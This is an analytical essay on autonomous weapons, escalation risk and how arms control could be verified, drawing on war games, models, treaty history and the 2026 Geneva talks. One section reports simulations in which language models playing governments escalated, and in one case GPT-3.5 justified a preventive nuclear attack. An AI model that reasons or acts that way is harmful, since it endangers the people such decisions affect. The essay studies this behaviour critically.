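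RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that this is because an attacker can expect a much stronger response if it kills people. If a state replaces its crews with drones, its forces may therefore be more likely to be attacked, though each attack may be less likely to start a war. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

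RAND's conclusions came from a single game, so they are best treated as a warning that such escalation is plausible. Without a second game in which the same players used slower weapons, nobody can tell how much of the escalation was due to speed. It would also be difficult to show resolve through autonomy settings outside a game, since a rival cannot normally see those settings.

Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that quick, intuitive judgement favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. They found support for this in an experiment that put people under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, Cold War texts by American officials, and a case study of Ronald Reagan. If they are right, fast weapons could be dangerous even if people made every decision, because those people would have to decide by instinct.

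### How readily people defer to a machine

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment to measure automation bias among 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to identify aircraft with help from an adviser. The adviser was either a person or an AI system, and was described as more or less competent.

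Horowitz and Kahn expected trust in AI to rise and then fall as people knew more about it. People who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, those who knew a little would overrate their own understanding and the machine, and those who knew a lot would recognise its faults. The results strongly supported this. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the adviser's apparent competence also affected the answers.

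However, Horowitz and Kahn could not assign people a background in AI the way they assigned them an adviser. People who know a lot about AI may also be better educated or more used to checking their work, and either could explain the difference. The respondents were also members of the public at home. Horowitz and Kahn reply that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to think about the task differently from anyone else. This is reasonable for the task itself, but a survey cannot reproduce the fear of being under attack.

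Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain experience with AI, but that depends on what they learn from it. The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, had learned to trust their system. Someone who has seen a machine succeed many times and never fail may be less prepared for its first mistake than someone who has seen it fail in exercises. Frequent software updates are also a problem, because an operator who has learned the faults of one version may know little about the next.

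### Language models in the place of governments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text of their own. In each simulation, one model controlled eight invented nations, some content with the world as it was and others wanting to change it. On each of 14 simulated days, a nation could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list that ran from peace talks to nuclear attack. Another model summarised the consequences. The simulations started with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis, and the researchers ran each combination of model and starting point ten times.

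They scored every action. A step that lowered tension counted as −2, military posturing as 4, non-violent escalation as 12, violence as 28 and a nuclear attack as 60. A nation that negotiated, postured and escalated non-violently on the same day would score 14. These are the results for the simulations that began without a crisis.

| Model | Violent actions, excluding nuclear | Nuclear actions | Average daily score |
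|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

Only 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, but the eight nations took so many actions that this averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per simulated fortnight. GPT-3.5's escalation score rose from about 10 at the start to 26 at the end, an increase of 156% (the paper gives 256%). Every model's score was higher at the end than at the start, though most of these rises were small enough to be due to chance. In some runs, scores also jumped suddenly, in no pattern the researchers could predict.

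GPT-4-Base had not been further trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. Rivera and colleagues report its results separately because nobody would normally deploy it. The difference between its results and GPT-4's suggests that this training matters a great deal, but GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had received similar training and still used nuclear weapons.

Military capacity rose for every model from every starting point, even though disarmament was on the list of actions and improved a nation's political stability. Rivera and colleagues call this an arms race dynamic. To show a spiral, they would have needed to make one nation arm in some runs and disarm in others, and see whether its neighbours responded. Without that test, the models may have chosen to arm regardless of what other nations did. The researchers also told the models each day how the nations' situations had changed, so hidden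 military forces were probably not the main cause of the build-up.

In one run, GPT-3.5 wrote that a rival's new nuclear weapons threatened its nation, and then launched a full nuclear attack to remove them. This is the reasoning behind a preventive war. Such written explanations may not reveal what determined the choice. Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models learned to escalate from writings on international relations, which discuss escalation more than de-escalation, but they did not test this.

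Other researchers compared language models with more than a hundred national security experts in a war game between the United States and China. The models' answers overlapped considerably with the experts'. But the models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers asked directly for a team's decision or had the model write out the team's discussion first. The simulated players hardly engaged with each other, and the models could not reproduce the effect of differences in the players' backgrounds. So a model might give a fair idea of what experts would usually recommend but be a poor guide to how an unusual leader might behave.

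All these models are now obsolete. In 2026 Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all of them. GPT-4 never used a nuclear weapon in Rivera's simulations, but the difference does not show that newer models are more warlike, because Payne's games started from a nuclear crisis and some of Rivera's started from peace. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that models will be cautious simply because they are more capable.

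The behavior of any of these models in a game is direct evidence only about that model with those instructions. This behavior would matter most if governments let similar models advise them or act for them. States that used the same model might share its tendencies, as all eight nations did in Rivera's simulations.

### A computed arms race between autonomous forces

*Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) simulates 30 years of competition between a leading nation, A, and a rising one, B. It uses system dynamics, a method that represents quantities such as budgets and drones as stocks, with equations for how fast each grows or shrinks. A computer calculates these changes over one short time step after another.

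In the model, two nations, A and B, each estimate how many autonomous systems the other has, decide how large a lead they want, and order more. When one nation builds up, the other notices and does the same. Money and personnel limit how much each can buy, while skilled scientists and access to parts such as chips make the systems better and more autonomous. Nation A starts with a richer economy and better weapons, but B grows faster. A also insists on more human control, which the model represents by giving A more operators per system and longer training.

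Wilmes and van Waas assumed that each nation overestimates or underestimates the other by about 25%. As a simpler example, suppose each nation only wants to match its rival, and A has 100 drones. If B overestimates by 25%, it builds 125. If A makes the same error, it builds 156, and B's next target is 195. With accurate estimates, both would have stopped at 100. The build-up also stops if one nation overestimates by 25% and the other underestimates by 25%, because the errors roughly cancel.

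They ran the model 5,000 times with different combinations of assumptions, and counted an arms race whenever either nation's defence spending rose by more than 50% in five years. That threshold is about 8.4% a year, close to the 8% that Diehl required in his study of past arms races. In their results, about 40% of runs produced an arms race, although their abstract describes arms races in "most" runs. Both nations met the threshold in 79% of those races, so about 32% of all runs produced a two-sided race.

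In the simulation, arms races were more likely when the nations reacted quickly to each other. Larger errors in judging its rival also made a nation more eager to build weapons. Both findings agree with spiral theory, but they follow from equations that already assume each nation arms in response to what it thinks the other has. The simulation is therefore more useful for showing how the parts of the theory interact than for testing it.

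Wilmes and van Waas also tested two policies. One was an agreement that a person must approve every action an autonomous system takes. The other was for A to obstruct B, for example by cutting off its chip supply, luring away its scientists or killing them. The table shows how often A had the more effective autonomous force at the end. The last column combines the others.

| Policy | Runs with an arms race | A ahead after a race | A ahead without a race | A ahead overall |
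|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% | 40% |
| Limit on autonomy | 29% | 12% | 49% | 38% |
| A obstructs B | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |

Wilmes and van Waas warn that limiting autonomy is bad for A, because A then wins only 12% of arms races instead of 26%. But there are also fewer races to lose, so A's overall chance of finishing ahead barely changes. Under these assumptions, A would give up very little to reduce the risk of an arms race by more than a quarter. Wilmes and van Waas also suggest that a limit on autonomy may intensify races by pushing nations to compete in numbers, though they found fewer races with the limit than without it.

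The simulated limit always works because neither nation can cheat. If B secretly broke a real agreement while A kept to it, A could do much worse than the table shows.

Obstruction looks attractive partly because the model leaves out its drawbacks. The model contains no diplomacy, alliances or war, so B cannot attack A for killing its scientists. When B can obstruct A in return, arms races disappear because each side prevents the other from spending, but two real governments that sabotaged each other's weapons programmes for 30 years would have many other reasons to fight. The percentages are shares of the model's runs and would change with different ranges for the assumptions, so a figure of 40% does not mean that a real arms race has a 40% chance of happening.

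### Experiments on what each side can see

Only one of these experiments deliberately varied how much human players knew about a rival's military capability. In *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, describes two war games it held in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They represented one nuclear power in a crisis with another over a small ally. Each player was randomly given an estimate of the rival's AI capability or told that it was unknown. Both groups had the same information about the rest of the rival's forces.

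In the opening round, players chose three responses from a list of 24. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups, and most players in both combined diplomacy with other measures. But a study this small could miss a real effect. If each group had about 15 players, and 40% of one group and 60% of the other truly favoured a tougher response, a standard test would miss the difference about four times in five. The result also does not support the claim that AI is not inherently escalatory, though CSIS takes it as evidence for this, because the experiment compared known AI with unknown AI and no group faced a rival without AI.

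The discussions did differ. Players who lacked the estimate wanted more contact with the rival and thought the crisis would be more stable if both sides understood each other's AI. They also proposed sending more surveillance aircraft to learn about the rival's AI, although some worried that this would undermine their attempts to calm the crisis. This is a small security dilemma, because gathering information can look like preparing to attack.

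In the later rounds the rival attacked, first with limited strikes on the ally and then with strikes on the players' own airfields, satellites and early-warning radars. CSIS concludes that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely only after fighting has begun. If so, these gaps may do the most damage during fighting, when there is least time to fill them. Because the rival's moves followed a script, the game could show how players responded to uncertainty but not whether two uncertain sides would drive each other to war.

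The other studies either kept visibility the same throughout or varied it only inside a computer.

| | What one side knew about the other's forces | Whether this varied |
|---|---|---|
| Lin-Greenberg | A briefing on the rival's military capabilities | No |
| Rivera and colleagues | Daily reports of changes in each nation | No |
| Wilmes and van Waas | The size of the rival's force, with an error of about 25% | The error varied between runs |
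| CSIS | The military balance, with or without an estimate of the rival's AI | Yes, but only for AI |

None of these studies tested whether people arm more when they cannot see a rival's build-up. A direct test would need two live teams that built up forces over several rounds. Some pairs of teams would see both how many drones the other side had and what the drones' software allowed them to do, some would see only the number, and some would see neither. If hiding the software raised the share of games that ended in an arms race from 40% to 60%, researchers would need about 100 games of each version for a good chance of detecting the change. Lin-Greenberg managed seven games in total, because experienced officers have little time to spare. Students or language models could play hundreds of games cheaply, but researchers would then have to show that officers and ministers would make similar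 choices.

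## What past arms control shows about inspection

Governments have negotiated limits on weapons that their rivals could easily observe, such as battleships, and on weapons that outsiders could hardly see at all, such as germs grown in a laboratory. These negotiations provide some of the evidence on visibility that experiments lack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why states refuse limits, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could give its rival enough access to make trust unnecessary.

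"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) attributes the scarcity of deals to a transparency-security trade-off. A deal has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state. If no amount of access meets both requirements, the states will not reach a deal.

### When satellites and spies are enough

Coe and Vaynman first work out when a deal can hold without inspectors. State A watches state B from outside, and time runs in periods, which might be months. In each period B can secretly invest in a new weapon. Under the deal, A makes concessions to B for as long as it detects no cheating. Such a deal is possible if and only if

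δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

- λ is the chance that one period of secret investment succeeds and gives B the weapon.
- τ is the chance that A detects an investment in that period if it has not succeeded.
- k is what one period of investment costs B.
- δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period.
- W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon.
- V is what B gets if the deal collapses before it has the weapon.
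- S is the surplus, or how much better off the deal leaves the two sides together than its collapse would.

W, V and S cover all future periods. A can offer B at most V + S for complying, because a larger offer would leave A worse off than no deal. If B cheats, it loses k. It then gets W if it succeeds, V if it fails and A notices, and V + S if it fails and A does not notice. Comparing this gamble with compliance gives the condition. The left side is the reward B risks by cheating, and the right side is what it stands to gain.

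Suppose δ = 0.9, k = 0.1, S = 1 and W − V = 5. If λ is 0.1, the right side is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.35 and the left side is 0.09 + 0.81τ, so τ must be at least 32%. If λ is 0.2, the right side is 0.8 and the left side is 0.18 + 0.72τ, so τ must be at least 86%. The table lists other values.

| Chance that one period of arming succeeds (λ) | Gain from the weapon (W − V) | Detection chance A needs (τ) |
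|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | None |
| 0.1 | 5 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 5 | Even 100% is too little |

A can deter B without catching every attempt. In the 32% case, a state that kept cheating until it either succeeded or got caught would get the weapon about one time in four. B still complies because the deal is worth more to it than that chance.

Holding S and V fixed while λ changes is a simplification. In the full model, a state that can arm quickly may also do better without a deal and so gain less by cheating. If W − V fell to 4 as λ rose to 0.2, A would need to detect 61% of attempts instead of 86%.

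New software for a drone may take only an afternoon to install. If A gets fresh information once a month, λ is close to 1, and τ hardly matters because B finishes before A hears anything. With the figures above, a deal would hold only if the software was worth no more than about 1.1 to B. Checks would have to be almost continuous to lower λ much.

The model also assumes that A learns immediately when B succeeds, since B would want to use its new strength as leverage. A state can demonstrate a nuclear bomb by testing it, but it would find it harder to prove what a drone's software can do, and might prefer to keep those capabilities secret until a war.

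### What inspectors add and what they give away

If satellites and spies are not good enough, B can let inspectors in. The condition above must still hold, with the higher detection chance that inspectors provide, and with S and V adjusted if the inspections have made attacking B more attractive. A second condition covers the risk that either side will break the deal openly:

1 + δW_A − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

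W_A is what A could expect from a conflict while B is open to inspection, and V is what B would get from a collapse after shutting the inspectors out. The right side is the total value of what the two states are dividing, which is 1 in each period and 10 in total when δ is 0.9. The left side is the current period's 1 plus what A could get by attacking and what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. If the left side is larger, no division of the total can satisfy both states.

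For example, suppose that without inspections A could expect 7 from a conflict and B could expect 2, and that the weapon would raise B's figure to 7. As in the earlier example, conflict destroys 1 and the weapon is worth 5 to B. Inspections can safely raise A's prospects from 7 to about 7.6 if λ is 0.1, but only to about 7.1 if λ is 0.2. So if B can build a weapon quickly, A needs more access but B can safely allow less.

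Coe and Vaynman prove that, if each period in their model is short and inspections reveal nothing of military use, a deal is always possible, however tempting the weapon. In their appendix, they add that a state without a deal stays closed to avoid weakening itself in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which both sides already expect.

How many military secrets an inspection exposes depends on what else is nearby. Plants that make nuclear material are large, few and slow, and often civilian. Turning that material into a bomb is small-scale work that a state could do at many military bases and disguise as ordinary explosives testing. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman think that Iran could not safely have offered more, because inspections of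 those bases would have helped the United States choose targets. Israel and the United States did bomb Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, including some that inspectors had visited for years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

Installing attack software on a drone is more like assembling a nuclear bomb than producing the fissile material for it. Installing the software is quick, leaves little for inspectors to see, and happens at sites full of other military secrets.

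### Iraq before 2003

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. The United States could not verify the suspension from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

UN inspectors could have found out more, but the CIA had agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq's Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the country's weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. His palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, but inspecting them would have shown how his guards operated. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger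 the regime. Most of the inspections Iraq obstructed were at such sites. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

Many writers have instead thought that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons, which would fit Baliga and Sjöström's model of ambiguity. Coe and Vaynman rely on research by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for this. But Saddam did tell an FBI interrogator in 2004 that inspectors would have shown the Iranians where to do Iraq the most damage. This also supports the trade-off, though the enemy in this case is Iran.

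Debs and Monteiro argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could have watched every possible site continuously for far less than the cost of a war. They conclude that Iraq would have accepted such inspections, and there would have been no war, if the inspections had not also threatened Iraq's security.

That conclusion is too confident. A 1998 American law had made removing Saddam official policy, so a clean report might not have satisfied Washington. Iraq let UN inspectors back in late 2002, including into presidential palaces. They carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no active programme, but the United States invaded anyway. Coe and Vaynman could reply that they had permanent monitoring in mind, not a few months of access. Still, the episode suggests that transparency alone would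 not have been enough.

### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

At Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, the main naval powers agreed to limit their large warships, with no provision for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new one. A treaty that capped the number of ships mainly required the Admiralty to notice an extra one. Its mistakes in 1909 had come from a harder task, predicting how fast Germany would finish its ships.

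Governments could not watch armies or air forces so easily. France could call up large numbers of trained conscripts, and factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors might have detected these preparations, but Britain refused to admit them. The Admiralty's stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which it thought acceptable only while other countries did not know. The minister in charge of the navy called the shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain was particularly worried about what France would learn, because it had promised to help defend France against Germany. The United States feared that Japan would discover the state of American defences in the Philippines. The talks on armies and aircraft produced no agreement.

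The naval treaties restrained the building of large warships for over a decade, until Japan and Germany abandoned the limits. Outside observers were better at counting ships than at measuring them. Coe and Vaynman note that spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage, which the Admiralty thought unimportant. British naval intelligence also missed a larger excess. Germany accepted a limit of 35,000 tons per battleship in the 1930s, but the *Bismarck* came to almost 42,000, and the British believed Germany's false figure.

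The inspections imposed on Germany after 1919 also had gaps, although British and French officials both thought they had worked well. In 1925, while Allied inspectors were still at work in Germany, the Germans opened a secret flying school at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, which the inspectors had no right to visit.

### The superpowers

A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. The Soviet government made a similar point at the United Nations in 1959. Most later agreements covered only what each side could check for itself.

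The 1964 talks on freezing missile numbers failed, but similar talks, known as SALT I, succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later success. These satellites were most useful once there were distinctive missile silos, which Vaynman and Volpe emphasise.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was harder to negotiate because it covered missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories that held secrets about stealth technology and radar.

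In the second round, the United States asked for inspectors at a single Soviet missile factory. A sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both sides accepted the new plan, knowing that the Soviet Union might still hide some violations.

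The table sets out the cases as Coe and Vaynman interpret them.

| | Could rivals check from outside? | Would inspections expose too much? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, 1991–2003 | No | Yes | No lasting deal |
| Large warships, from 1922 | Yes | Inspections unnecessary | Deal without inspectors |
| Armies and air forces between the wars | No | Yes | No deal |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | No | Yes | No deal |
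| SALT I, 1972 | Yes | Inspections unnecessary | Deal without inspectors |
| INF, first round | No | Yes | No deal |
| INF, second round | No | No, after changes | Deal with inspectors |

The theory fits all seven cases, and much of the evidence comes from what officials told each other in private. Coe and Vaynman add that the arms races in these three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the trade-off arose in some very expensive rivalries, but not how much of that spending it caused. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases themselves. And it is hard to measure how much an inspection would expose except by asking officials, who may call the risk acceptable once they want a deal for other reasons. This may have happened in the second INF round, when the Soviet Union had a new leader.

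### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, set up Biopreparat within about two years of signing. Biopreparat looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business but did secret weapons research. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

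In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

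The United States, which had given up its own germ weapons in 1969, had accepted an unverified ban partly because it saw little military use for them. In terms of the formula, American officials thought W − V was small, so hardly any monitoring was necessary. But the need for monitoring depends on how much the potential cheater values the weapons, and Soviet leaders evidently thought germ weapons were worth having. Governments could easily make the same mistake about weapons as untried as autonomous ones.

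Later attempts to add inspections ran into the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets. From 1992, British, American and Russian experts visited some of each other's laboratories, but the visits soon stopped amid disputes over access, and Russia never opened its military biological sites. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections for all parties. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a secret programme and that their visits would risk exposing secrets from its drug companies and its biological defence research.

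### Politics and the meaning of "adequate"

How good verification has to be may depend more on politics than on spying. Nancy Gallagher argued in *The Politics of Verification* (1999) that no technical calculation can settle the question. American officials in the 1970s called verification "adequate" if it would reveal a violation large enough to matter while there was still time to respond. This standard leaves room for disagreement, because people who already distrust the rival will think that even a small violation matters.

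In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or secret tests, while the United States wanted at least seven. They settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect for itself. This result fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, but it is hard to believe that four extra inspections a year would have made a decisive difference to either detection or espionage. The US president also needed the Senate's approval, which gave him other reasons to insist on a higher number.

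Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic disputes over verification are difficult only because the trade-off is usually severe, so each side refuses the access that would satisfy the other's hawks. That probably goes too far, because their own formula still allows wide political disagreement. With λ at 0.1, an official who puts the value of cheating at 3 will accept a 10% chance of detection, while one who puts it at 8 will demand 65%. Intelligence about the rival may narrow this disagreement, but officials still have to judge how the rival would use the weapon.

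In 2026 work, Vaynman herself emphasises domestic political change as a reason rivals reach agreements. The INF Treaty is the clearest case for this view. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and in September 1986 the Soviet Union agreed at Stockholm to let foreign inspectors observe its military exercises. Those inspections were unrelated to the new sensor, so Soviet policy on secrecy seems to have been changing more generally. SALT I fits less well, because Leonid Brezhnev had already led the Soviet Union for eight years when he signed it.

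Political change can also undo an agreement. Good monitoring allows two willing governments to commit themselves, but it cannot make a government willing. Japan's governments grew more hostile to the naval limits during the 1930s, even though rival navies could count battleships as well as before.

### Whether arms control fails when states need it most

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, argued in 2026 that arms control fails against hostile states. Its founder, the strategist Colin Gray, had argued more generally in *House of Cards* (1992) that states hostile enough to need arms control will not accept or respect limits that matter, while states that trust each other do not need it.

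Besides germ weapons, sceptics can cite a large radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in breach of a 1972 treaty on missile defence. American satellites found it in 1983, but the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. Russia later tested a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. The United States publicly accused Russia of the violation in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019, after Russia had deployed the missile.

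These cases are a serious problem for Coe and Vaynman's model because the United States did detect the violations, and the model assumes that A always punishes the cheating it detects. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, had asked in 1961 what a government would do after catching a cheater. If A responded only half the time, it would need to detect 64% of attempts instead of 32%. In the case where it had needed to detect 86%, even detecting every attempt would not be enough. Democracies may hesitate to respond because the evidence is secret, the violation seems small, or they do not want to lose the rest of the agreement.

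But the sceptics' conclusion is too broad. Washington and Moscow were enemies when they signed SALT I, and under the INF Treaty they destroyed almost 2,700 missiles as inspectors from the other side watched. A list of violations omits the weapons that a state would have built without a treaty. The record supports the narrower claim that an agreement is fragile if a hostile state can gain a lot by breaking it and expects little response.

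### The end of New START

The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads while covers hid the warheads' design. The two governments stopped the inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and stopped sharing data.

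The State Department reported in early 2025 that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024. American officials could not be sure because they could still count silos and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. They did not think any excess was large enough to threaten the balance.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Its text allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. The inspections had worked for nine years, and the trade-off between transparency and security had not suddenly worsened, but relations between the two governments had collapsed. This pattern fits Gallagher's and the sceptics' explanations better than Coe and Vaynman's.

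### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years drawing up an instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be binding. The convention restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols, which bind only the states that join them. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that treaty negotiations would not start at once.

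Most states had wanted more. In October, a UN committee voted 163 to five to call for negotiations on an instrument, with the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus against. But the Geneva conference decided by consensus, so any state could block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a report that strongly favours a treaty, describes how Russia objected in the last hours to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three in the morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions had gone.

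The most detailed account of the mandate, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), does not mention verification. A group of government experts will set out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states can put it into practice, and will recommend whether the result should become a binding protocol. The group will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. Its work on implementation could in principle include ways to check compliance, but it must decide by consensus, and the convention has never had inspectors.

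The starting point is a set of elements that the experts adopted by consensus on 4 September, their chair told a UN meeting. According to 日本時事新聞, these call for a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on the types of target and on how long and where a weapon operates, a way to deactivate it where feasible, and measures against automation bias. Most of these depend on software settings or training, which outsiders cannot see. The elements do not cover weapons when the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. Russia could argue that this exempts the drones that struck Zaporizhzhia, because an operator had chosen the petrol station as the target.

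Such rules might reduce harm to civilians even if nobody verified compliance, since many armed forces train their soldiers to follow the law of war. They would do less to slow a spiral, because they would not limit how many drones a state has, and a worried neighbour could not confirm that the drones followed the rules.

An unverified ban can hold if states have little to gain by breaking it. A protocol to the same convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in war, and 111 states have joined it. The protocol has no inspections, but armies have had little need for these weapons because they have had other ways to disable enemy soldiers. States probably have far more to gain from autonomous weapons. The United States told the conference that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on them, and proposed a non-binding document that would not be ready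 until the end of 2029.

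## Ways to check military software, and measures that need no inspection

If the Geneva talks produce binding rules on autonomous weapons, states will need a way to show that their weapons comply. The table compares five kinds of check that researchers have proposed or that are based on past treaties.

| | What it could prove | What it would leave open | What inspectors would learn | Has anyone tried it? |
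|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the number of armed drones | Declared sites hold no more than the limit | Who or what decides to fire, and whether other sites hold more | Where the drones are | Yes, for tanks, missiles and bombers |
| Hardware that requires a person to act | The weapon, as inspected, cannot fire without a key | Whether the person thinks first, and whether the owner later removes the lock | How the firing circuit works | Only by owners, to guard their own nuclear weapons |
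| Sealed record of each attack | Nobody has changed the record since the attack | Whether the record was true to begin with | When weapons fired, and more in a dispute | No, it is a sketch |
| Supervised tests | The tested version behaved well in those tests | Other situations and later versions | What the weapon recognises and what fools it | For nuclear explosions, but not for autonomous weapons |
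| Monitoring of computing power | Known chips did no undeclared large training run | What small programs can do | How many chips a state has and how it uses them | Not under any treaty |

### Limits on numbers

A limit on the number of armed drones would cap how many more a state could use after a software update, without restricting the software itself. The state described earlier, with 1,000 drones and 200 pilots, could attack with 200 drones before an update and 1,000 after it. If a treaty held it to 300 drones, the same update would add only 100, and a cautious neighbour could prepare for 300 instead of 1,000.

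Inspectors would also need a way to recognise an illegal drone. Under New START, every missile and bomber had its own identifying number, so one without a listed number would have been a violation wherever it was found. If a state mixed 50 unnumbered drones with 500 numbered ones, inspectors who examined 30 at random would find at least one of the 50 about 95% of the time. A state that wanted to avoid detection would therefore keep the extra drones somewhere else. It is difficult to hide jets that need runways and maintenance crews, but a few lorries could hide hundreds of small drones.

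### Hardware that requires a person to act

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) suggested that a weapon should work only with physical keys that hold the codes of the operator and the responsible commander. The operator might also have to take one unmistakable action to select a target and another to start the attack.

The United States has fitted nuclear weapons with coded locks since the 1960s to stop thieves and rogue officers from using them. The locks could reassure a rival only if the owner let it examine the firing circuit, which might teach the rival how to disable the weapon.

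Even a perfect lock would prove little about human judgement. Gubrud and Altmann observed that American policy required an operator to "select" targets but did not explain what this meant. The operator might have to place a cursor on each target, or might simply say "go" when the software had found only one group. Gubrud and Altmann wanted commanders to have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. A lock cannot check for this, and it would accept input from an operator who approved a hundred targets a minute or from a small program wired to the button.

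States would also have a strong military reason to remove the lock. Ukrainian and Russian drones home in on targets by themselves because jamming cuts their radio links, and a drone that needed a fresh command at the last moment would fail if it were jammed.

Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells, as long as these waited for a human decision whenever there was time. An exempt system must be able to fire on its own, so inspectors would still have to check its software to find out when it was set to do so.

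### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

Gubrud and Altmann also proposed a way to check attacks afterwards. The operator's console would record the pictures on the screen, the commands, the identity codes and a video of the operator's hands. Because this record would contain many military secrets, the state would keep it and give inspectors only its cryptographic hash.

A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file of any length. With SHA-256, a common formula, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different hash. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible hashes, so in practice nobody can reconstruct a long recording from its hash or make a second recording with the same hash.

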